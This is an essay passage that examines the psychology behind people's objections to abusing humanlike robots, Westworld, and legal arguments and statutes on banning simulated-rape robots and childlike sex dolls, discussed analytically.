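One explanation is that people see a mind in whatever someone harms. In four experiments, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) found in *The Harm-Made Mind* that people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state if someone had intentionally harmed it. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, participants who read that a nurse had deliberately unplugged such a patient's food supply credited the patient with more mind than those who read that she had simply done her job. Swiderska and Kuester, who study how people see minds in robots, explain this as an assumption that if one mind intends harm, there is another mind to receive it. However, a fifth experiment found that harm made people attribute less mind to victims who were conscious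 to begin with.

If this is why people object to robot abuse, they should object less once convinced that the robot feels nothing. This explanation would fit the viewer who found it hard "not to think of the robot as a living creature", but not those who said that the robot had no feelings and condemned its attackers anyway.

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein claim more broadly that people supply a victim for any act they think wrong. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, a Sentience Institute paper, summarises Gray's view that people perceive every moral violation as involving someone who acts and someone who suffers. The sufferer need not be the robot. Someone who condemns simulated rape might name women in general, the user's next girlfriend or the user himself. If someone defending the act ruled out one of these victims, the critic would probably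 name another.

In experiments that Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward published in 2014, people who had to answer quickly were more likely to see victims in acts designed to be victimless. This suggests that people perceive victims automatically rather than inventing them later to justify a judgment. If so, few people outside philosophy believe in harmless wrongs, and when people call robot abuse wrong, they also think it hurts someone, even if they can't immediately say whom.

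According to a related theory in the same Sentience Institute paper, the more people see something as an agent, the less they see it as a possible victim. On this theory, people would feel less sympathy for Rizzbot, which had caused offence before the punch, than for hitchBOT, which was only hitchhiking.

People may instead be judging the attacker's character. In a 2011 study by David Tannenbaum and colleagues, participants compared a man who beat up his unfaithful girlfriend with one who beat up her cat. They thought that beating the woman was the worse act but that the man who beat the cat was the worse person. Observers can therefore learn a lot about someone's character from an act that isn't especially harmful. If this explains the reaction to robot abuse, people would care most about what the attacker wanted, and learning about the robot's circuits would do little to change their judgment.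 They would forgive an engineer who kicks a robot to test its balance, but condemn a man who kicks it because he likes to see it struggle.

Many people also fear what the attacker will do next. One participant in the video study wrote that someone who wants to treat a robot badly "likely also would want to treat people poorly". If this fear were their only reason for objecting, people would stop objecting once they were sure that the abuse would never spread to people. Mulert's example of an islander who lives and dies alone is meant to make readers sure of this. But a reader can accept the story and still fear the islander because they imagine meeting such a man.

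Finally, people may feel disgust and look for reasons afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and are glad they did it. Many students said this was wrong because of the risk of pregnancy or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminded them that the story excluded both, some admitted they had no reason but still thought it wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. If this view is right, a person who condemns robot abuse will go on doing so after losing every argument, and making the scene less revolting will soften her judgement even if nothing else changes.

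Critics doubt that the students lacked reasons. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the study in 2015 and found that many participants did not believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought that incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason even if an interviewer won't accept it. The link with disgust is also weaker than it once seemed. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the results of many experiments and found that an unrelated disgusting smell or picture made people's moral judgements only slightly harsher, if at all.

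The written answers in the video study best fit the explanation that people object to the attacker's character, at least for the two-legged and humanoid robots. Haidt would warn against trusting such answers, because people write down reasons that sound respectable. A better test would tell some viewers that the robot feels nothing, others that the attacker is a technician checking its joints, and others nothing at all. Hearing that the robot feels nothing should calm viewers more if they object because they see a mind in it, while hearing that the attacker is a technician should calm them more if they object to his character.

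### Why does the consent defence fail to persuade?

Suppose a man tells his friends that he owns a robot that begs him to stop, and that he enjoys ignoring it. They look appalled. He explains that the robot is a machine that cannot consent or refuse, so he has harmed nobody. He is right about the robot, but his friends already knew that and still want to know why he enjoys ignoring its pleas.

His friends are worried about him, and his defence is only about the robot. Even if he showed that nobody's consent was missing, as the no-consent-needed reply claims, they would still have learned that he enjoys the sight of someone pleading. He would have to explain what he gets out of the abuse, which more detail about sensors and software would not do. They might accept that he was rehearsing for a play, or half accept that he had a strange fantasy and was sickened by the real thing. If he only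 repeated that the robot could not feel, they might start to wonder whether he refrains from abusing people only because people can feel.

His wording also makes the claim harder to accept. In almost every other conversation about sex, "she could not consent" is an accusation, made about children and about women who were unconscious or too drunk to understand. When he offers the same words as an excuse, they sound at first like a confession. Men who have abused people also often say "nobody was really hurt." A listener who hears both phrases may stop listening before the man explains that his case is different.

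His reply satisfies some people. One viewer of the spider-like robot said that "you can do whatever you want to it", because it was a robot. The reply is also the right correction for anyone who believes that the robot suffers, or who wrongly concludes that he has raped it because it cannot consent. But it does not persuade people who already accept that the robot does not suffer and was not raped, and who object anyway.

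His friends may be wrong about him. They have inferred his character from what he did, and the explanation may be more innocent than they suppose, but he has to talk about himself to persuade them.

### What does Westworld add?

Many people have formed their view of robot abuse from *Westworld*, an HBO series that began in 2016. Rich guests visit a park modelled on the Wild West, where robots called hosts look and act exactly like people. The guests may do whatever they like to the hosts, including raping, torturing and murdering them, and the park assures the guests that the hosts cannot suffer.

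In *It's Westworld. What's Wrong With Cruelty to Robots?* (2018), the psychologist Bloom and the neuroscientist Harris argue that watching the series makes viewers feel sure about a question that a philosophy seminar would leave open. The robot hosts seem to be people, and the guests who abuse them seem to be monsters. Bloom and Harris add that torturing such robots would probably damage the torturer even if the robots were not conscious. They concede that there is only weak evidence that violent video games are harmful, but they think Westworld would be more dangerous because harming a host would feel the same as harming a person.

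*Westworld* persuades viewers that the hosts suffer partly by showing them evidence that the guests don't have. The New Republic's *Westworld's trigger warnings* explains that the park wipes the hosts' memories every night, but that in their dreams they can still recall being tortured or killed. There would be no point in faking dreams that no guest will ever see, so viewers reasonably conclude that the hosts really experience them. The Ethics Centre's *Bladerunner, Westworld and sexbot suffering* says that these robots are conscious and feel real anguish. Human actors also play the hosts, so viewers see pain on human faces. Viewers who pity the hosts are therefore drawing the right conclusion from what the series shows, but it doesn't follow that they should pity a doll with a motorised head, which offers no such evidence.

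The guests can't always tell hosts from humans, and this affects how viewers judge them. In one scene that Gavaghan and King describe, a guest cannot tell whether a woman is a host, and she asks him whether that matters. It matters a great deal, because a man who shoots what he takes for a robot may kill a human being. Nobody runs that risk with the sex robots on sale in 2026. The scene is a good argument for making robots easy to recognise.

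In the series Westworld, a guest known as the Man in Black drags a robot host called Dolores into a shed to rape her and tells her, "I want you to fight." If the writers had established that Dolores felt nothing and that he knew it, viewers would have no reason to pity her, but most would probably still find him repellent because his words show that he wants to rape someone who resists.

### Are these reactions evidence that the abuse is wrong?

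Philosophers often use reactions to particular cases as evidence. Eskens, for example, relied on the judgement that an adult seriously wrongs an unconscious child even if the child is never worse off. But critics say that people's reactions to robots are unreliable evidence, like readings from an instrument that responds to the wrong thing.

There are good grounds for thinking that people who see harm to the robot are mistaken. In the study by Ladak and colleagues, a humanlike body was among the features that most increased concern, yet a manufacturer can put that body on a machine with no more of a mind than a washing machine. Ward and colleagues describe seeing a mind in a harmed robot or corpse as an intuitive error. Some people who felt sorry for the spider-like robot called their own feeling irrational. A whimpering robot may still seem hurt after you have read its code, just as a line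 in a familiar optical illusion still looks longer after you have measured it.

Gavaghan and King think that people should learn to correct the error of responding to machines as if they had feelings. Companies could exploit it, for example by selling a robot dog that seems sad until its owner buys it an expensive robot brother. They suggest "turning down the emotional volume" when dealing with humanlike machines, and they are wary of moral taboos that would blur the line between things that deserve concern and things that only seem to. Anyone who accepts Kant's argument will worry that people who learn to ignore a robot's apparent distress will also respond less to real distress. But a person who cannot ignore a machine's pleading is easy to manipulate.

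The World Economic Forum's *The ethical issues we'll have to face as we learn to live* (2016) suggests that if people cannot help seeing suffering in lifelike robots, ethics may have to adapt, and might count violence towards a robot as wrong even though the suffering is imaginary. This gives the illusion too much weight. An audience cannot help seeing a magician saw his assistant in half, but he has not hurt her. The audience's distress may be a reason not to perform the trick in front of small children, but it is no reason to object to his practising it alone.

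One reason to trust these reactions is that they may be about the abuser rather than the robot. A viewer who thinks the robot is in pain is mistaken, and critics explain her mistake by pointing out that people readily see minds in machines. But if she thinks that a man who laughs at the robot's pleading is enjoying something bad, she need not be mistaken about the robot. The critics' explanation does not undermine this judgement, because the judgement does not depend on the robot having a mind. The man sees the same humanlike behaviour as she does, and chose the robot because of it.

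Critics can answer that people are not very reliable judges of character. They tend to read too much into a single act and give too little weight to the circumstances. A viewer who sees 35 seconds of a stranger kicking a robot knows almost nothing about him, and Watkins, whose fans expect him to be outrageous, may have been performing for them. People can also easily confuse a judgement of character with a prediction. When participants said that people who abuse robots will go on to abuse people, they were making a factual claim. The research on that claim is thin, and the participants' confidence does not strengthen it.

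A reaction therefore deserves more weight when the person having it knows the facts and when it does not depend on a prediction. Pity for Spot gives little reason to condemn a man who was only testing its balance. The judgement that it is bad to enjoy a simulated rape as a rape deserves much more weight, because people still hold it after learning that the robot feels nothing, and because it concerns what the user is there to enjoy.

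It is also compatible with the permissive intuition Eskens started from and with the mild judgements of Koverola's readers. A person can consistently be untroubled by a lonely man with a robot and disturbed by a man who wants the robot to beg. These reactions would conflict only if both were about the robot's consent.

People who condemn owners for abusing humanlike robots may be wrong about what those owners are like. People who were hostile to sex between men often made a similar mistake. Many believed that gay men were predatory or incapable of love, and a good number changed their minds when they learned that a son or colleague was gay and saw that he was much the same as before. Condemnation of the robot owners should weaken if friends and partners who knew about the robots found the owners as considerate as anyone else, but researchers have so far questioned only the owners, not the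 people who live with them.

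## Should the law forbid acts that have no victim?

A legislature needs stronger grounds for banning what a man does with his robot than his friends need for avoiding him, because a ban allows a court to fine or imprison him. Many liberals rely on the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in 1859 and under which the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. By that standard, if the robot feels nothing and the man is no more dangerous afterwards, the state should leave him alone, however badly he behaves.

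Legal moralists hold that the wrongness of an act can be a reason for the law to restrict it even when nobody suffers. Few of them think it is always a sufficient reason, because the law would then have to restrict wrongs such as breaking a promise.

### Danaher's argument for a ban

In 2014 Danaher used legal moralism to build a tentative case for criminalising the use of robots to act out rape or child sexual abuse:

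1. The criminal law may properly regulate morally wrong conduct, even if it has no harmful extrinsic effects.
2. Acting out rape or child sexual abuse with a robot is a wrong of the kind that the criminal law may regulate.
3. So the criminal law may properly regulate it.

Danaher wrote "regulate" because he did not assume that offenders should be punished harshly. He thought prison would probably be disproportionate and suggested fines, therapy or education. He also acknowledged that the drawbacks of a ban might outweigh the reasons for it.

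Danaher takes his support for the first premise from the philosopher Steven Wall, who starts from the common view that the law may sometimes protect people's well-being. Wall argues that people cannot live well without self-respect, which depends on decent moral habits, so if the law may protect their well-being, it may also protect their character. He answers the complaint that this takes away their freedom by arguing that a penalty can make an option harder to take without removing it, and that losing one option can leave a person freer overall. Danaher thinks the second point might be true of someone with a compulsive desire.

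A ban probably wouldn't improve anyone's character, though. A man who gives up his robot because he fears a fine may still want what he wanted before. The habit might weaken over time, or he might keep imagining the same acts.

Danaher also draws on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who thinks the criminal law should deal with public wrongs, which the whole community has reason to call the wrongdoer to account for. A man who beats his wife commits a public wrong even at home. Duff thinks the law may criminalise an act only if the act is immoral, calls for a collective response and deserves public condemnation. In his view, some hate speech and extreme pornography can meet these conditions even without further harm. Danaher argues that simulated rape can too, because in a society that has often excused rape, it matters to everyone whether people take rape seriously.

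Danaher's defence of the second premise resembles Sparrow's later argument about character. He claims that anyone who enjoys simulated rape either wants to commit the real thing or is disturbingly insensitive to what the scene means. He cites a 2012 experiment in which Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked people to do things like smash a fake baby's head on a table or hit someone's knee with a fake hammer. People found this very hard, although they knew they could do no damage. Danaher infers that a man who enjoys simulated rape either lacks this reluctance or has worked to overcome it. But stunt performers overcome it too, and nobody thinks worse of them. The case against the robot's user depends on what he enjoys, and we can't learn that from the experiment.

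When Danaher summarised his argument on an Oxford ethics blog, a reader described another kind of user, who prefers robots to people and is excited by the fact that the machine feels nothing. Danaher admitted he had not considered this, but he doubted that such a person would need the robot to imitate refusal.

Punishment is much easier to justify if the user mistakes the robot for a person. English courts can convict people of attempting crimes that they could not have completed. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), a man who believed he was carrying illegal drugs was guilty of an attempt, although his powder was harmless vegetable matter. Someone who attacks a robot believing it to be a woman has the same kind of guilty intention. But someone who has bought a doll with a motorised head, which can cost over $20,000, is unlikely to mistake it for a person.

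### Could uncertainty favour a ban?

Danaher added that if the robots led to more rapes, supporters of the harm principle could back a ban too. If the robots prevented rapes, he thought the benefit would clearly outweigh the wrongness of the simulation. He expected the evidence to be ambiguous, as it has been so far, and suggested that this ambiguity might be a weak reason to ban robots made for simulated rape.

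Danaher's reason comes from the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who points out that women who will never be raped still change their lives for fear of it, for example by avoiding certain places. Green thinks the law can improve the attitudes that contribute to this fear, and that the most effective laws may not be rape laws. Danaher suggests that banning robots for simulated rape could help. The law might also forbid people to use other sex robots until the robot had clearly signalled agreement. However, a robot that always agreed would meet that requirement, so the law could promote the ever-consenting partner that Gutiu objects to.

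A ban is not obviously the cautious choice, because if robots prevent some attacks and encourage others, banning them could lead to more attacks than it prevented. Danaher could reply that Green is concerned with society's attitudes, not the behaviour of a few owners. But it is just as uncertain whether banning a machine that hardly anyone owns would change those attitudes.

### Does the argument prove too much?

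Danaher has doubts about his own argument. He sympathises with the harm principle and accepts that readers who dislike his conclusion may reject the kinds of legal moralism that lead to it. On the blog, he said it "wouldn't bother me greatly" if his argument were a reductio of those views, showing that they have an unacceptable consequence.

In the article, he worries about two such consequences. A law against simulated rape might also have to cover people who "kill" robots for fun. If it is wrong to treat a sexual partner as an object, the law might also have to cover all sex with robots. He answers the first worry with Patridge's distinction between representations of sexual violence and ordinary virtual murder. He answers the second by saying that if a robot is only an object, using it as one is no worse than using a hammer, though he concedes that robots may not fit neatly into that category.

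It is harder to keep the argument from also applying to fiction and fantasy. Danaher took his account of bad character from writing about video games, so it also gives lawmakers a reason to punish people who enjoy simulating rape in a game. Bans on games such as No Mercy restrict what people can buy, but prosecuting players for enjoying them would go much further.

Danaher thinks the case against robot users is stronger than the case against game players because a player acts through a character, while a robot's user acts with his own body. He is answering the philosopher Gert Gooskens, who argued that players do not really intend what their characters do. The difference may make it easier to judge the robot's user, but it does not make every player innocent. A man who fills notebooks with descriptions of rapes he would like to commit reveals more about his moral character than many robot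 owners do, even if he has never touched a robot. If the law may protect moral character, it has at least as much reason to concern itself with his notebooks as with their robots.

Duff's theory offers a better limit on what the law may forbid, because a legislature could decide that private fantasies do not call for a public response. It would then have to explain why the private use of a robot does. It could answer that a company designed, advertised and sold the robot, so the public would be responding to more than one man's imagination. But that is a better reason for acting against the company than against its customer.

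### Sellers and private users

Privacy is another reason to act against companies. To catch people who abuse robots at home, the police would have to watch or search their homes. In 2014 Danaher suggested that this might be practical, since many robots would be connected to the internet, and that people might care less about privacy than they used to. He did not welcome the surveillance, but he gave privacy too little weight. People who have lost some of their privacy still have a claim to the rest, especially in the bedroom. He is more persuasive when he says the law could concentrate on makers and sellers, as many countries do with illegal drugs.

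In *Child sex dolls and robots*, Chatterjee tries to justify restrictions on childlike dolls on the basis of harm. Chatterjee argues that modelling a doll on a real child violates the child's dignity even if she never finds out, much as Lancaster argued about adults. For dolls not modelled on a real child, Chatterjee appeals to "cultural harm", McGlynn and Rackley's term for how sharing sexual images without consent leads people to take sexual violence less seriously. An open trade in childlike dolls could similarly make the abuse of children seem normal.

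This would justify a ban on selling the dolls or making them for sale. But Chatterjee, following Hadeel Al-Alosi's work on fantasy material, would exempt an object that someone makes for himself and never shows to anyone, because something nobody else knows about cannot affect the culture. By the same reasoning, a supporter of the harm principle could back a ban on selling adult-form robots that imitate refusal, but not a ban on what Mulert's islander does.

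A claim of cultural harm is still a claim about effects, so it needs evidence as much as a claim about later crimes does. Suzanne Ost, who criticised the English law against purely imaginary images of children, would prohibit only behaviour that causes actual harm. A legislator who assumes that the dolls damage the culture may be relying on moral disapproval without admitting it. Preventing cultural harm could also justify restricting many other things, such as popular novels that treat rape as romance, which probably influence far more people than a robot that costs as much as a car.

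### Danaher's case against experiments

In 2014 the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that childlike robots might help treat paedophiles as methadone helps treat heroin addiction. Danaher (2019), in *Regulating Child Sex Robots*, considered whether governments should permit experiments to find out. He generally favoured experimenting with a new technology while its effects were uncertain, so he said he was arguing to some extent against his own earlier view. He concluded that governments should restrict childlike robots, though he thought fines or entry on a sex offenders register might be enough.

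He accepts that good evidence for Arkin's idea would justify letting selected therapists use the robots. But he doubts that tests would be worth the money and effort, partly because he sees little reason to expect the treatment to work. Therapists now teach people who are attracted to children to control the desire rather than find another outlet for it. Experiments on anger also suggest that venting a feeling can strengthen it. In one, people who hit a punching bag while picturing someone who had angered them were more likely to punish that person afterwards.

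Danaher also doubts that researchers could tell whether the treatment had worked. Psychologists and medical researchers have published many results that others could not repeat. Most people attracted to children keep it secret, so researchers could study only the few who come forward or get caught. If governments allowed tests anyway, he would want researchers to register them in advance, publish every result and avoid funding from the industry.

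His doubts about research make his position hard to overturn. He says that evidence of a benefit would defeat the case for a ban, but that researchers probably could not obtain it. A ban could therefore continue even if the robots would have protected children. These doubts apply equally to claims that the robots cause abuse, so they do not by themselves favour restriction. He also relies on caution and his moral judgement of the act.

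The philosophers Moen and Sterri challenge that judgement, arguing that a paedophile who uses an object to avoid harming a child shows respect and concern for children. Danaher replies that choosing the lesser of two evils does not show good character, since beating someone up is better than killing him but still bad. The comparison is not very helpful, because a beating has a victim. His better point is that the user's restraint is admirable only if the robot actually helps keep him away from children.

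Cook, in *How is the law going to deal with child sex robots?*, quotes a blog post in which Danaher called the act "symbolically harmful" and added that he would not want to encourage the state to look too closely for other such acts. Both the post and the later paper are about childlike robots, so they do not show that he would now ban adultlike ones.

### What does the law forbid in late 2026?

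Legislators have also focused on childlike dolls. The United Kingdom still has no specific offence of making or owning one, so prosecutors have used the Customs Consolidation Act 1876, which forbids the import of "indecent or obscene" articles. According to Chatterjee, border officials said in 2017 that they had intercepted 123 dolls in just over a year and that seven people faced charges. In one case that year, a man received two years in prison for importing a doll but only eight months for making and possessing indecent images of children, although such images usually have real victims.

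Other English laws don't cover the dolls well. Possessing an obscene cartoon of a child can be a crime, but a doll is probably not an "image" under that law. Obscenity law is broader, but it punishes publishing obscene material, not merely owning it.

The UK Parliament's *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026), now in the House of Commons, would change this and would also let the authorities seize the dolls. Its sponsor is Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat MP. Ministers backed the bill in the UK government's *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls* (September 2026) and said that anyone caught with a doll could face up to five years in prison. Parliament published papers for the committee stage in October, and its record of 5 November showed that the bill was not yet law.

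The government's main reason is child protection. It says police find these dolls while investigating people suspected of abusing children, and prosecutors have called them a possible "indicator of other offending". A reviewer of Danaher's later paper objected that even if every burglar had a tattoo, that would not justify banning tattoos. Danaher answered that a sexual interest in children connects the doll with abuse, while nothing similar connects tattoos with burglary. This connection is a good reason to investigate anyone found with a doll, but a law against possession also punishes owners who are cleared of everything else.

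Germany has had such a law since 2021. Section 184l of its criminal code punishes making or selling a childlike sex doll with a fine or up to five years in prison, and buying or owning one with a fine or up to three years. Parliament passed it as part of a law against sexual violence towards children. On 21 May 2026, Germany's constitutional court rejected two complaints against the section (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2026). According to the summary in HRRS, a German criminal law journal, Judge Offenloch dissented. He considered the section moral legislation without a sufficient rational basis, and an impermissible intrusion into the core of private life.

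South Australia's Attorney-General also presented the state's *Criminal Law Consolidation (Child-Like Sex Dolls Prohibition) Amendment Bill* (2019) as a way to protect children, by acting against child exploitation material and, more broadly, child sexual abuse. In the same year, Australia's federal parliament made possessing a childlike sex doll a crime nationwide.

The US House of Representatives passed the CREEPER Act in June 2018. It would have banned the import and sale of childlike sex dolls and robots, on the grounds that they lead to rape and "normalize sex between adults and minors". The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. Some states have acted on their own, including Florida, which bans the dolls under its obscenity law. Danaher notes that the Supreme Court has protected virtual child pornography as free speech, and that makers of childlike robots might seek the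 same protection.

Whether these measures cover robots depends on their wording. The CREEPER Act named robots. The German section applies to a "physical replica" and the Australian federal offence to a doll "or other object", and both terms seem broad enough to include a robot. The title of the British bill mentions only dolls. Chatterjee would avoid the problem by defining the offence in terms of a "simulated child", so that courts would not have to decide whether an object is a doll or a robot.

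None of these measures applies to a robot that looks like an adult and imitates refusal. English obscenity law might cover selling one, since it applies to articles that tend to "deprave and corrupt" their likely audience and need not involve children. But lawyers disagree about whether a doll is an "article", and a customer who used the robot at home would not be publishing anything.

The case for banning childlike dolls is stronger than the case for banning adult-form robots. Nobody has shown that the dolls lead to abuse, so legislators who vote for a ban act from caution, moral disapproval or both. Caution is reasonable when the possible harm is the abuse of a child and a ban would deprive few people of anything they could defend wanting. It is a weaker reason to ban adult-form robots, partly because adults may lawfully act out a rape with each other. A reader of Danaher's blog post asked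 why a couple should be free to do this when a man alone with a machine is not. Mulert's moral answer is that the couple's negotiation expresses respect, but it would be strange to imprison a man for not negotiating when he had nobody to negotiate with.

### A beaten robot as damaged property

The law usually treats a beaten robot as damaged property. In England, a man who smashes his neighbour's robot without a lawful excuse commits criminal damage, just as if he had smashed the neighbour's car. If he smashes his own robot, he does not, even if the robot says "please stop". Only the owner's consent matters. Boston Dynamics could let a man kick Spot because it owned the robot, and the company behind Rizzbot could sue because nobody had permission to choke its robot.

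Dogs, like robots, are property, but English law punishes an owner who causes his dog unnecessary suffering. That law protects the dog for its own sake, a reason that doesn't apply to a robot that cannot suffer. To protect such robots from their owners, a legislature would need another reason, such as Darling's concern about what cruelty does to people. It would also have to define which machines the law covered, so that engineers could still use dummies in crash tests.

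Damages depend largely on the cost of repair, so a vandal who cuts through an expensive factory robot arm may owe much more than a gang that spends an hour tormenting a cheap humanoid as it pleads with them. Most people would think worse of the gang, and they can condemn it without legal action.
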